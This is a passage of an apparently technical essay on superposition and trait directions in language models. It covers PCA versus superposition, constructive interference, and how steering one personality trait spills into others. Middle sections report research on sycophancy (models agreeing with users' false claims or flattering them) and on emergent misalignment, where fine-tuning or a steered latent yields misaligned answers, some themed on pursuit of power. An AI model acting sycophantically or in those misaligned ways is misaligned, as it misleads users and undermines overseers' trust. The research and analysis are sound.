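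PCA finds the combinations of variables along which data vary most. For two equally variable and positively correlated features a and b, the combination with the most variance is (a + b)/√2, and the remaining variance lies along (a − b)/√2. A network with one dimension for the pair keeps the sum and discards the difference. If a is active at 0.9 and b at 0.3, both readouts are 0.6, the same as if both features were active at 0.6. Later layers therefore receive the pair's total activity without information about how it is divided between a and b.

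Rising correlation cannot explain the collapse, because in this set-up the correlation falls with density, from 0.75 for very rare features to 0.6 at a density of 50 per cent. Instead, the ReLU removes interference less often as density rises, because it does so on inactive features and dense features are seldom inactive.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition seem to be complementary strategies. PCA works better as features become more correlated, superposition works better as they become sparser, and models use a mixture when features are both. This suggests, though the paper doesn't test it, that a model would represent dense, correlated traits using PCA. The researchers were also much less sure that the geometry of their toy models carries over to real networks than that superposition does.

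### Interference that helps

In the collapse experiment, sharing a direction destroys information. Prieto and colleagues showed that it need not, provided that the features are related in the right way. Their argument starts from the network without a ReLU, whose best solution is PCA. The matrix WᵀW then projects the list of activation levels onto the m components with the most variance, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. Write εᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ for the error on feature i, with all levels measured from their averages. Rearranging the readout formula gives

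interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ − εᵢ

Now suppose that the features vary in at most m independent ways, however many features there are. Statisticians would say that their covariance matrix has a rank of at most m. The projection then loses nothing, every εᵢ is zero, and

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

In *constructive interference*, the interference is a fixed fraction of the signal and exactly makes up for the feature's own direction being too short. In the simplest case, two traits always have the same activation level t and share one dimension, each with a squared length of ½. The readout of either trait receives t/2 from its own direction and t/2 from the other's, which adds up to t. Both readouts are therefore perfect, even though the inner products alone would show heavy interference.

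When two traits share a direction, their readouts are perfect only while the traits rise and fall together. If one trait appears at level t without the other, both readouts are t/2. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer matches the signal on new inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data. Raising one trait while holding the other fixed requires such an input.

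Real data are only approximately low-rank, so some variance always lies outside the m components. The resulting errors can make inactive features appear active. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of these false activations, so a network can use constructive interference and filtering at the same time, even for the same feature.

### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

To test the idea on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used words as features, since they could know exactly which words were present without having to make the features up. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They turned each stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a one for every word that occurred in that stretch. Such a list, which ignores word order, is called a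 *bag of words*. They trained the same type of network as in the original toy model on about 1.6 million of these lists.

In a network with 200 hidden dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings clustered together. The months formed a circle, because each month shares contexts with its neighbours. No two months were at right angles, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovered 98 per cent of their variance. The researchers call this *linear superposition*, meaning that the directions overlap but a linear readout can still recover each feature to within a stated error. If recovering the features that accurately requires a non-linear decoder, they are in non-linear superposition.

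The word "Beatles" shows how the readout of one feature can depend on other features that occur with it. The word is too rare to have a dimension mostly to itself. When the researchers gave the network an input containing only this word, the readout recovered almost nothing. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames added to the readout. Context improved the readout in 81 per cent of the held-out passages that contained the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting it.

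"Christmas" is more frequent and has a longer direction, but its readout was still only 0.2 when the word appeared alone, against a target of 1. Words such as "December" raised it in ordinary passages, again in 81 per cent of cases. The readout is therefore too low when the word appears in unusual surroundings. A trait stored in the same way would be hard to detect without the features that usually accompany it. The readout for honesty, for example, might be strong in warm, careful prose and weak in a rude but true remark. Nobody has tested this for traits, but it follows from the mechanism.

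Frequency also affected how the network stored a word. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition, counting a word as recovered if the score passed 0.5. More than half of the 10,000 words were in neither group, presumably because the network did not store them well enough. Traits are likely to be dense, so they would probably resemble the 522 frequent words more than the rest.

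That comparison is weaker evidence for shared directions than it might seem. Superposition, by definition, requires only that inner products differ from zero, and in a trained network almost all of them do, if only slightly. Also, 522 words would fit into 800 dimensions without any overlap. The count shows that a linear readout works for frequent words, but not how far their directions overlap or whether the overlap helps.

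A network can also arrange features sensibly without storing each one well. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the words whose readouts recovered less than 30 per cent of the variance, the clusters remained. The network had grouped these words correctly based on the words around them. Similarly, if the directions for agreeableness and warmth lie close together, the layer could be recording which group the traits belong to and little about either trait.

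### Narrow layers and short directions

A narrow layer is the more obvious of two conditions that push a network towards shared directions. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs of opposite directions, and the ReLU filtered the interference. With twelve, it gave every feature a direction at right angles to the others.

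The word network behaved similarly. As its layer grew wider, the months changed from a circle to nearly orthogonal directions, while the rarer Roman numerals still had an ordered, overlapping structure. So frequent features shared directions in narrow layers but were among the first to separate in wider ones. Dense traits might separate well before a layer reaches thousands of dimensions.

*Weight decay*, a common training technique that penalises large weights, works against this. It usually adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Storing d features by filtering requires directions of about length one, so the squared weights add up to roughly d, whereas those of a projection onto m components add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for the projection. A network under weight decay can therefore lower its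 loss by storing shared components. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, the word clusters that had weakened at 800 dimensions reappeared.

This matters because language models are usually trained with weight decay, which can make a wide layer behave like a narrow one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured the effect in image classifiers whose internal vectors had 384 dimensions. At the lowest weight decay they tried, 29 principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and at the highest, six did. These networks had to distinguish only ten kinds of image, so they had little need for more dimensions, whereas a language model certainly does. Still, a layer's nominal width is not a reliable guide to how much room it has for traits.

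The same researchers also found that features that occur together moved apart in one case. They trained small networks with two hidden dimensions to decide which of seven classes had the most evidence in the input. When the evidence for one class always appeared together with the evidence for another, the directions of the two classes ended up at right angles. When activity ran through all seven classes in a cycle, so that neighbours were often active together, the directions settled into a fixed cyclic order. Stevinson and colleagues interpret this as avoiding interference and consider it an open question whether networks filter interference or use it.

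The task may account for part of the difference. To determine which of two classes has more evidence, a network needs the difference between them, which a merged component discards. The pattern of correlation also matters. Prieto and colleagues point out that in the correlated pairs of the original toy model, every principal component carries significant variance, so PCA cannot compress the data without making the members of a pair indistinguishable. Constructive interference needs many features that follow a few common causes, so it would be more likely among traits if a few things, such as a writer's mood or the type of text, governed most of them at once.

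The word experiments leave several gaps. They use the same matrix to store and read features, but a language model can read a feature along a different direction from the one it was written along. They also treat each word as either present or absent, whereas traits come in degrees. The researchers found word clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared rather than predict the next one. The researchers also say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

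Features may be more likely to share directions when texts are longer. When Prieto and colleagues increased the amount of text behind each bag of words, more features were active at once, fewer components were needed to explain the variance, and a linear readout could recover more of the input. A trait expressed over a whole conversation is closer to the case of their long samples than to that of their short ones.

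### Five correlated traits

Which components the layer keeps can matter a lot, as an example with five traits shows. Suppose each trait has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The component with the most variance is the sum of all five traits divided by √5, and its variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The other four components are contrasts between traits, such as agreeableness minus honesty, divided by √2. Each has a variance of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The shared component therefore has 44 per cent of the total variance of 5.

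In a linear network, leaving out a component increases the loss by that component's variance. If all features are equally important, training therefore keeps the components with the highest variance in the layer, as many as there are dimensions. The shared component has more variance than an independent feature with a variance of 1, and the contrasts have less, so the contrasts are among the first components dropped when there are too few dimensions. With a ReLU, several rare features can share a dimension, so the contrasts keep their dimensions only if they reduce the loss by more than the rare features would.

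Weight decay can remove the contrasts even when there is plenty of room. In a linear network with a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, storing a fraction g of a component with variance s costs

s(1 − g)² + λg

The optimal g is 1 − λ/(2s), or 0 if that is negative. The contrasts disappear once λ reaches 1.4, but the shared component remains until λ reaches 4.4. The table gives the fractions kept at a few penalties and the resulting cosine between any two of the five trait directions.

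| Penalty λ | Shared component kept | Each contrast kept | Cosine between two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

The penalties in this example have no counterpart in a real model, where the same weights serve many purposes. But the example shows that overlap between correlated traits can range anywhere from negligible to complete in a layer that has a free dimension for each trait.

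At one end of the table, the layer stores only the shared component, so all five traits have the same direction and a push along it moves all five readouts equally. If that component is stored in full, a push of size 1 changes each readout by 1/√5, or about 0.45. A developer who pushes hard enough to lower the readout of agreeableness by 1 also lowers those of honesty, diligence and the other two traits by 1. No other vector would change one readout without changing the rest equally, because the layer stores only one number for the five traits.

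If the layer stores all five components in full, the trait directions are at right angles, and a push along one does not change the others. A push along the shared component still moves each of the five traits by 0.45, and a developer could include much of that component unintentionally. If the developer estimates the agreeableness direction from texts in which the traits have their usual correlations, texts that differ by 1 in agreeableness also differ by 0.3, on average, in each of the other traits. The estimate includes these differences, so steering along it moves each of the other traits 30 per cent as much as agreeableness. Two trait directions estimated this way have a cosine of 0.64, even though the features themselves do not overlap.

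### Inseparable without crowding

Traits can be unsafe to edit separately even when they are not in superposition. When only the shared component of the five traits remains, a linear readout recovers just 44 per cent of each trait's variance. Because no readout recovers the traits individually, they are not in superposition by the definition of Prieto and colleagues, unless one accepts an error of more than half the variance. Superposition happens when a layer is crowded, but these traits are completely inseparable even if the layer has dimensions to spare.

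Strict superposition preserves the individual features, so someone who knows the directions and has the right decoder can recover them, whereas merging the features into one component loses them. When agreeableness alone changes, four fifths of the change's squared length lies in the four smaller components (the contrasts) and one fifth lies in the shared one. If a text raises agreeableness by 1 and leaves the other traits unchanged, a layer without the contrasts therefore registers a rise of 0.2 in all five.

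Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of overlap. *Incidental interference* occurs when unrelated features that rarely appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions to save space. *Structural interference* occurs when features share dimensions because they are related in the data, as the days of the week are. They regard incidental interference as a compression trick that one would like to undo, and structural interference as part of what the model represents.

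Their illustration has three dimensions and five features. Rock, paper and scissors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart as in the earlier example, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Pushing along the rock direction therefore disturbs paper and scissors but not heads or tails. Ivanov and colleagues prove more generally that features interact only within the subspaces they share. Spillover among correlated traits might follow the same pattern, so that an edit to agreeableness disturbs the traits that usually accompany it but no others. Limiting the spillover this way would help if those traits were brevity or cheerfulness, but much less if they included honesty.

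The two kinds of overlap also differ in when they cause errors. A bias can usually filter out interference from incidental overlap, because the feature it affects is inactive at the time. But if honesty tends to be active whenever agreeableness is, a bias does little to keep agreeableness from interfering with it.

Whether language models merge traits to this extent depends on how much distinguishing the traits helps with prediction. Pretraining text contains courteous liars and rude people who tell the truth, and a network that cannot distinguish them will predict some of their words badly. This favors keeping agreeableness and honesty separate during training. But the distinction improves prediction only where one trait appears without the other, and the more strongly the traits are correlated in the training text, the fewer such cases there are.

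## The case that a trait is not a single feature

The arguments for separate directions and for shared ones both treat agreeableness as one feature with one activation level. Superposition theory makes predictions about features, but people use "agreeable" for many kinds of behaviour, and a network trained to predict text may have no single feature that matches the word.

A trait could be a *detector*, which is on when the text shows the trait and off otherwise. It could be a *graded* quantity with some level at every token. Or it could be a *summary* of several features. Apologising, hedging and praising might each have their own feature, and "agreeable" would be a name for text in which several are active. Each possibility leads to a different kind of spillover.

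Suppose a flattery detector turns on when its readout passes a threshold of 0.5, and a developer pushes some other trait with a strength of 5. If the two directions have an inner product of 0.05, the push adds 0.25 and the detector stays off. If the inner product is 0.12, the push adds 0.6 and the detector is on at every token. Spillover is therefore absent until the inner product passes 0.1, and then it appears abruptly. If flattery is graded instead, the same pushes raise it by 0.25 and 0.6. A bias can't filter out these changes, because a low level of a graded trait carries as much information as a high one.

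If traits are summaries of several features, pushing one trait can move another even when the features themselves are all at right angles. For example, if agreeableness and honesty each consist of ten equally weighted features, and three of these, such as hedging, belong to both, the two trait directions have a cosine of 3/10. A push on agreeableness then moves the honesty readout 30 per cent as far as the agreeableness readout. In general, for traits made of n and m features with s in common, the cosine is s/√(nm). Pushing only the seven agreeableness features that honesty lacks would leave both the honesty readout and the model's hedging unchanged, and would still move the agreeableness readout 84 per cent as far as a full agreeableness push of the same length.

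Superposition among the narrower features would add little to this if their overlaps were random. If two traits were each the sum of ten features, the hundred overlaps between them would mostly cancel out, and in a layer with 4,096 dimensions the two sums would typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Small overlaps add up only if they mostly have the same sign. If every pair of features had a cosine of 0.02, the cosine between the traits would be about 0.2.

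### Levels on a scale

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A representation contains a *presence-coding feature* if a linear classifier can recover a discrete property from it, such as whether the token is the word "cat", and a *value-coding feature* if a linear readout can recover a real number from it, such as an angle or a coordinate. "Value" here means a number, not a moral value, so "graded feature" is the clearer name.

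One experiment demonstrated graded features using the locations of cities. A small network received pairs of cities, drawn from the 1,000 most populous in the United States, and learned to output their relative position as one of eight compass directions. Each pair appeared only once across the training and test data, so no cities were correlated. The network nevertheless arranged its city vectors like a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities explained 98 per cent of the variance in the coordinates of the others (R² = 0.98).

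The network also used these coordinates. It answered 97.94 per cent of test pairs correctly. When the researchers kept only the directions that carried the coordinates, which removed over 90 per cent of the dimensions, accuracy was 93.16 per cent. When they removed only the coordinate directions, it fell to 22.43 per cent. The results were similar for a network that added whole numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy was 100 per cent at first, 93.99 per cent with only the graded features and 3.11 per cent without them.

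A map of a thousand cities needs only two features, one for each coordinate, and their directions can be at right angles. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors because their coordinates are similar. Someone who counted each city as a feature would find a thousand heavily overlapping directions in a small space and might wrongly conclude that the cities were in superposition.

Overlap between trait vectors can be mistaken for interference. If a network stores warmth as a level along one line, the vectors for a courteous reply and an affectionate one can have a cosine of 1 without interfering. If it stores warmth and formality as two coordinates, then "friendly", "professional" and "curt" are points on a plane. Steering towards "friendly" then changes how professional the text is, even in a wider layer, because the two descriptions partly refer to the same coordinates.

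Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of geometry by checking whether the arrangement follows co-activation in the data. The arrangement of the months of the year in their word experiments did, but that of the cities could not. Traits are harder to classify because patience and care, for example, may occur together in text and also depend on a common coordinate. The city task was also designed to reward using coordinates, while predicting the next word may reward something else. The researchers leave separating the two cases in realistic models to future work.

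### Sycophancy comes apart

Some of the best evidence that traits are summaries comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily or flatter them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished between agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model had been shown to get right, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim. They independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present, and estimated a direction for each behaviour.

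In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The early layers seem to hold a general agreement signal, which later layers split according to whether the user is right.

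Steering confirmed most of this separation. Averaged over layers, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.63 percentage points and the more affected of the other two behaviours by 1.02 points. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering that changed the rate of praise by 38.75 points changed another behaviour by 7.89. The averages include layers where steering did very little. Depending on the model and the behaviour, the intended effect was both sizeable and at least three times as large as the side effect in only 11 to 63 per cent of layers.

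Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that this result is compatible with earlier work that steered "sycophancy" as a whole with a single vector. A difference of averages overlaps with every behaviour that its examples mix together, so a coarse vector moves several of them at once. On this account, sycophancy looks like a single trait only because the examples combine those behaviours.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows how such a vector can do harm. Its sycophancy direction captured agreement in general, and steering against it did more damage to correct agreement where there was less sycophancy to remove. With a casual prompt, the model agreed sycophantically in 93 per cent of cases, and steering cut correct agreement on hard facts by 3 per cent. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed sycophantically in only 5 per cent of cases, but steering cut correct agreement on hard facts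 by 30 per cent.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a study of how people perceive chatbots, also divides sycophancy into three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share an overall construct. People saw obsequiousness as negative and excitement as positive, so a developer would probably want to reduce the first and keep the second. But these factors describe people's judgements, and a network need not divide the trait the same way.

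*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) also proposes building sycophancy from personality traits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) suggests three recipes based on HEXACO, a six-dimension model of human personality. One combines more gentleness, flexibility and dependence with less prudence. Another combines more flexibility and liveliness with less sincerity. If these facets had equal weights and directions at right angles, the two kinds of sycophancy would have a cosine of 0.29 because both include flexibility. Subtracting the first recipe would also raise prudence, a facet of conscientiousness, and this spillover would occur because the recipe defines sycophancy as including low prudence. Both papers offer their compositions as hypotheses to test.

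### Traits assembled from latents

Researchers can also look for a trait's parts among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, steered the Big Five traits this way in an 8-billion-parameter model, using a dictionary of 32,768 latents. For each trait, they ranked the latents by how much they differed between text high and low in the trait. They then searched for how many latents to raise and lower to express the trait most strongly without reducing the model's score on a general-knowledge test too much.

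Steering for extraversion took the fewest latents, with nine raised and four lowered. Conscientiousness took 18 raised and 21 lowered. Openness took 25 raised latents, the upper limit of the initial search, and judges found it the hardest trait to recognise in the steered text. These numbers are consistent with the idea that a trait is a summary of several features, but they are not a count of its parts, because an autoencoder can split one feature of the model into several latents and the search chose whatever number worked best for steering.

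The ranking method may also have missed parts of a trait that appear in few texts, because Courtis and Hu averaged the activations over many texts before passing them through the autoencoder. A latent that fires strongly on one text in a hundred adds only a hundredth of its strength to the average, which can leave it below its threshold. They also did not measure whether raising one trait's latents changed the other four traits, although they expected it to.

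Research on *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data, gives evidence both for and against the view that a trait is a single feature. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a single "toxic persona" latent became more active as the share of incorrect code or health data in the fine-tuning set grew, and the increase was visible when that share was 5 per cent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 27B with one latent made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. So a single direction can have a strong effect on a broad disposition.

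Other latents also caused misalignment. In the second study, steering with a fifth of the candidate latents did so, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 each caused a distinct form of it. Most shared a theme, the pursuit of power and control. "Misaligned" therefore seems to be a summary of several characters, some of which are broad features themselves. However, the predictions of superposition theory depend on how often a latent fires in ordinary text, which can't be inferred from how strongly it responds to bad training data.

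### What the dense latents represent

If traits were single dense features, we might expect to find them among the latents that Sun and colleagues studied in Gemma 2 2B, which they called dense if they fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens. When they removed the space these latents spanned, almost no dense latents came back, with dictionaries of either 16,384 or 32,768 latents. Denser latents also tended more strongly to form opposite pairs. They scored each pair by multiplying the cosine between the two latents' reading directions by the cosine between their writing directions, which gives 1 for a perfectly opposed pair. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9.

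They sorted the dense latents into six classes:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Context-binding latents, common in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches and seem to follow the current topic.
- Nullspace latents barely affect which token comes next, and some of them regulate how confident the prediction is.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter.
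- Meaningful-word latents separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- PCA latents reproduce the direction in which the activations vary most.

No class of dense latent resembles a personality trait or a moral value. Much of the dense activity near the output is bookkeeping. At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40 per cent of the dense latents and alphabet latents made up 20 per cent.

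This is weak evidence that traits are not dense features. The classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers tested for properties such as position, spelling and parts of speech, so a latent for formality would have been left unexplained. The texts they describe using were also mostly web pages, and politeness or caution might be far more constant in an assistant's replies.

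Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features. A trait would be this kind of sum if it were a summary of other features. They also warn that dense latents may span the right space without lining up with the model's true dense features. Dense latents are active together so often that mixtures of the true directions reconstruct the activations just as well. A latent that looked like warmth could therefore be a mix of warmth and something else.

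### How often a model expresses a value

Counts from real conversations provide further evidence about density. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's assistant Claude expressed to users. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for judgement rather than plain facts. A language model then labelled the values in each conversation, and human reviewers agreed with the labels in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked.

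Conversations averaged 4.0 value mentions, and only 1.4 per cent had none, but even the most common value, helpfulness, appeared in only 23.4 per cent. Professionalism appeared in 22.9 per cent, transparency in 17.4 per cent, clarity in 16.6 per cent and thoroughness in 14.3 per cent. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or fewer than about 123.

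If these values are treated as binary features, most would be good candidates for superposition. Only helpfulness and professionalism have a kurtosis below the capacity model's threshold of 3, at about 2.6 and 2.7. Transparency has a kurtosis of 4.0, and a value that appears in 0.04 per cent of conversations has one of about 2,500. Many of the rare values are also tied to particular tasks, as "healthy boundaries" is to relationship advice, so they would seldom be active together.

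But the result depends heavily on how finely one divides the values. Huang and colleagues note that "historical accuracy" and "epistemic humility" both fall under honesty. Suppose honesty covered a hundred such labels, each present in 0.5 per cent of conversations and independent of the others. At least one would appear in 39 per cent of conversations, so honesty would be dense even though each label was rare.

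The labels also record the values that stand out. A model can answer truthfully throughout a conversation without "honesty" being listed, when truthfulness is unremarkable. Accuracy appeared in only 5.3 per cent of the sample, but the researchers had removed the mainly factual conversations, where it would be most expected. The counts are therefore a better guide to how often a value stands out than to how often a network represents it.

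### Token, reply or conversation

These percentages are all per conversation, whereas those of Sun and colleagues are per token. Whether a trait counts as dense can depend on which measure is used. Suppose that every conversation has ten replies of 200 tokens, and that the model apologises in 5 per cent of its replies, independently of one another, using ten tokens each time. By comparison, a formal tone might run through every token of 30 per cent of conversations and be absent from the rest.

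| Unit | Apologising, density | Apologising, kurtosis | Formal tone, density | Formal tone, kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.25% | 398 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Reply | 5% | 18 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Conversation | 40% | 1.2 | 30% | 1.8 |

Apologising occurs in more conversations than formality does, but it is more than a hundred times rarer when counted by token. The two counts lead to opposite predictions about which trait should have its own direction.

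The token is the right unit for superposition because a layer has a separate vector for each token, and interference happens within that vector. The relevant tokens are those at which the network represents the trait, which may differ from those at which a reader can see it. The word "the" looks the same in a warm letter and a cold one, but the model may represent the letter's warmth in its activations there, where it can influence the next adjective. The context-binding latents show that models keep some information active over long stretches. A model could also store the tone at a few tokens and retrieve it when needed through attention, which lets one token's vector draw on those of earlier tokens. Even a constant tone could then be sparse. Counting words or labels can't distinguish these cases.

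### The measurement that would decide

A more direct test would run the model over a large sample of ordinary text, with no instruction to show the trait, and record the projection v·h of each token's activation h onto a trait direction v. The sample should resemble the pretraining text, where most of the model's directions presumably formed, with a second sample of assistant replies for comparison. A detector should produce two clumps of values, one near zero. A graded trait should produce a single broad hump with a kurtosis of about 3 or less. A summary of a few rare features should produce a long tail and a high kurtosis.

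The projection has to be raw, without the threshold that a sparse autoencoder applies. Sun and colleagues used raw projections for their position latents because a direction may carry information even when its latent does not fire. Suppose a trait's level follows a normal distribution and a latent fires only when the level is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The latent is then active on 2.3 per cent of tokens, and its output has a kurtosis of about 190, compared with 3 for the trait itself. A latent that rarely fires may therefore reflect a trait that varies all the time.

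Kurtosis can't settle everything, because a sum of many rare features starts to look graded. If a trait is the sum of n independent features that each have a kurtosis of k, its own kurtosis is

3 + (k − 3)/n

With binary features at a density of 1 per cent, the kurtosis falls from 98 for one feature to 13.6 for a sum of nine, 6.8 for a sum of 25 and just under 4 for a sum of 100. Interference also lowers kurtosis, because the projection onto v includes small contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps with v. Comparing v with random directions in the same layer would show how much of a low kurtosis comes from interference and how much from the trait.

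Researchers would also need an intervention to tell a graded trait from a summary of many parts. They could estimate directions for apologising, hedging, praising and the trait's other known parts, remove those directions from v, and steer with what remains. If the model uses a general level of agreeableness to set these behaviours, steering with the remainder should still change all of them together. If the trait is only a summary, the remainder should have little effect, though overlooked parts could also produce a weak one. In that case, the density and kurtosis of the parts would matter more than those of the trait, and two traits would affect each other mainly through the parts they share.

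## What measured trait and value directions show

Researchers have measured cosines as high as 0.75 between trait directions in large language models. If a shortage of dimensions were the only cause of overlap, these cosines would be close to zero, so some traits must overlap for another reason. Training may have merged traits that occur together, or the examples used to estimate the directions may have mixed them. These explanations predict different sizes and signs of overlap, and different behavior when researchers steer the model.

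### How much overlap crowding explains

The lower bound on total squared overlap, n(n − m)/m, gives the minimum price of crowding. For n = 100,000 features in a layer with m = 4,096 dimensions, it is about 2.3 million. There are about ten billion pairs, counting each in both orders, so the average squared inner product is at least 0.00023, and a typical inner product is about 0.015. In general, the typical (root-mean-square) inner product is at least

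√( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

Adding more features hardly changes this. A million features would raise the typical inner product from 0.0153 to 0.0156, because the bound never exceeds 1/√m. Random directions also have a typical cosine of 1/√m, so a network that packs its features as evenly as possible does little better than one that places them at random. In either case, an edit leaks about 1.5 per cent of its size into a typical other feature. Crowding would make an inner product of 0.6 typical only if the layer had about three dimensions.

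The bound is an average, so individual pairs can exceed it. In this example, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 23, and a single cosine of 0.6 contributes only 0.36 to that sum. Crowding therefore allows a large overlap between two particular traits, but it doesn't explain why those two overlap rather than some other pair.

The right baseline may also be higher than 0.015. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so any two contrasts between texts tend to lie along the same few directions. If nearly all the variation lay in 25 dimensions, unrelated contrasts would typically have a cosine of about ±0.2. Two traits with a cosine of 0.1 could then be unrelated, but a cosine of 0.6 would still need explaining.

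### Nervous and careless in Qwen2.5-7B

Feng and colleagues found several overlaps of this size among their ten trait directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The cosine was 0.601 for "nervous" and "careless", 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless", 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable", and −0.714 for "calm" and "careless". Even the smallest of these is about 40 times the typical overlap from crowding.

Three of the four overlaps largely reflect one relationship, between neuroticism and conscientiousness, because opposite ends of a trait have strongly negative cosines. Calm and nervous are the two ends of neuroticism, and dependable and careless are the two ends of conscientiousness.

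The researchers tested whether the overlap affects behaviour by steering with the nervous direction alone and having GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100 for both nervousness and carelessness. The last column of the table shows how carelessness changed when they steered with the careless direction instead.

| Strength α | Nervousness, nervous vector | Carelessness, nervous vector | Carelessness, careless vector |
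|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 | 96.2 |

Increasing α from 0 to 2 on the nervous vector raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. The inner-product formula would give 60 per cent. But the two scores may not respond equally to a push, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. If the two vectors are about equally long, a nervous push at α = 2 contains as much of the careless direction as a careless push at α = 1.2. The nervous push brought the carelessness score to only 18.2, while a careless push at α = 1 brought it to 83.8.

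The cosine therefore greatly overstated the spillover in behaviour. Feng and colleagues also measured how often the model gave unsafe replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. The rate was 25.3 per cent without steering, 29.1 per cent with the careless vector at α = 1 and 21.1 per cent with the nervous vector. So two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 had opposite effects, though each changed the rate by only about four points.

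The researchers also tested a pair they considered independent. They held the "outgoing" push at 1 and varied the "compassionate" push from −1 to 2. At layer 20, this changed the agreeableness score by between −5.7 and +7.4 points and the extraversion score by between −0.8 and +1.1, which is within the margin of error. But agreeableness started at 91 out of 100 and had little room to rise. At the strongest push, extraversion moved 15 per cent as much as agreeableness, not far below the 18 per cent for the overlapping pair, nervousness and carelessness. The spillover was small, but this is little evidence that the pair is more independent than the overlapping one.

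Additivity, one part of the linear picture, held up well. At α = 1, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding the two vectors raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum.

### How examples can create a cosine

When two contrasts each change both traits, the estimated directions overlap even if the network stores the traits at right angles.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are the true directions of two features, both of length one and at right angles. The examples for the first trait raise feature 1 by 1 and feature 2 by m, and the examples for the second trait do the reverse. The estimated directions are

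v₁ = w₁ + m w₂

v₂ = m w₁ + w₂

Their inner product is 2m, and each has a squared length of 1 + m², so

cosine = 2m / (1 + m²)

If each contrast also moves the other trait by 0.6, the cosine is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88, even if the features don't overlap. The cosine is larger than 0.6 because both estimates mix the two features. Each contrast needs to move the other trait by only a third to produce a cosine of 0.6, and by 0.45 to produce one of 0.75.

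Some mixing of nervousness and carelessness seems likely. A model told to write as an anxious person may well produce more disorganised text, and one told to be careless may sound more flustered. Feng and colleagues suggest that the two traits overlap because anxiety often appears in text alongside reduced attention. If so, the association could have shaped the model's directions during training, the examples it wrote for estimating them, or both.

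Steering can help distinguish mixing from overlap between features. In the mixing example with m at a third, a push along v₁ moves feature 2 a third as far as feature 1. If the cosine of 0.6 came from overlapping features, each read out along its own direction, the push would move feature 2 60 per cent as far. The measured 18 per cent is closer to a third. The comparison in the table also fits mixing better. Under mixing, a nervous push at α = 2 would contain only two thirds of a careless push at α = 1, which might be too weak to make the text obviously careless.

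This isn't decisive, because later layers could read carelessness along a direction that avoids nervousness, which would reduce the spillover from a real overlap. But the measured cosine isn't evidence that the two traits share a direction in the network, since modest mixing in the examples would produce the same number.

### Regression directions in Llama 3.3 70B

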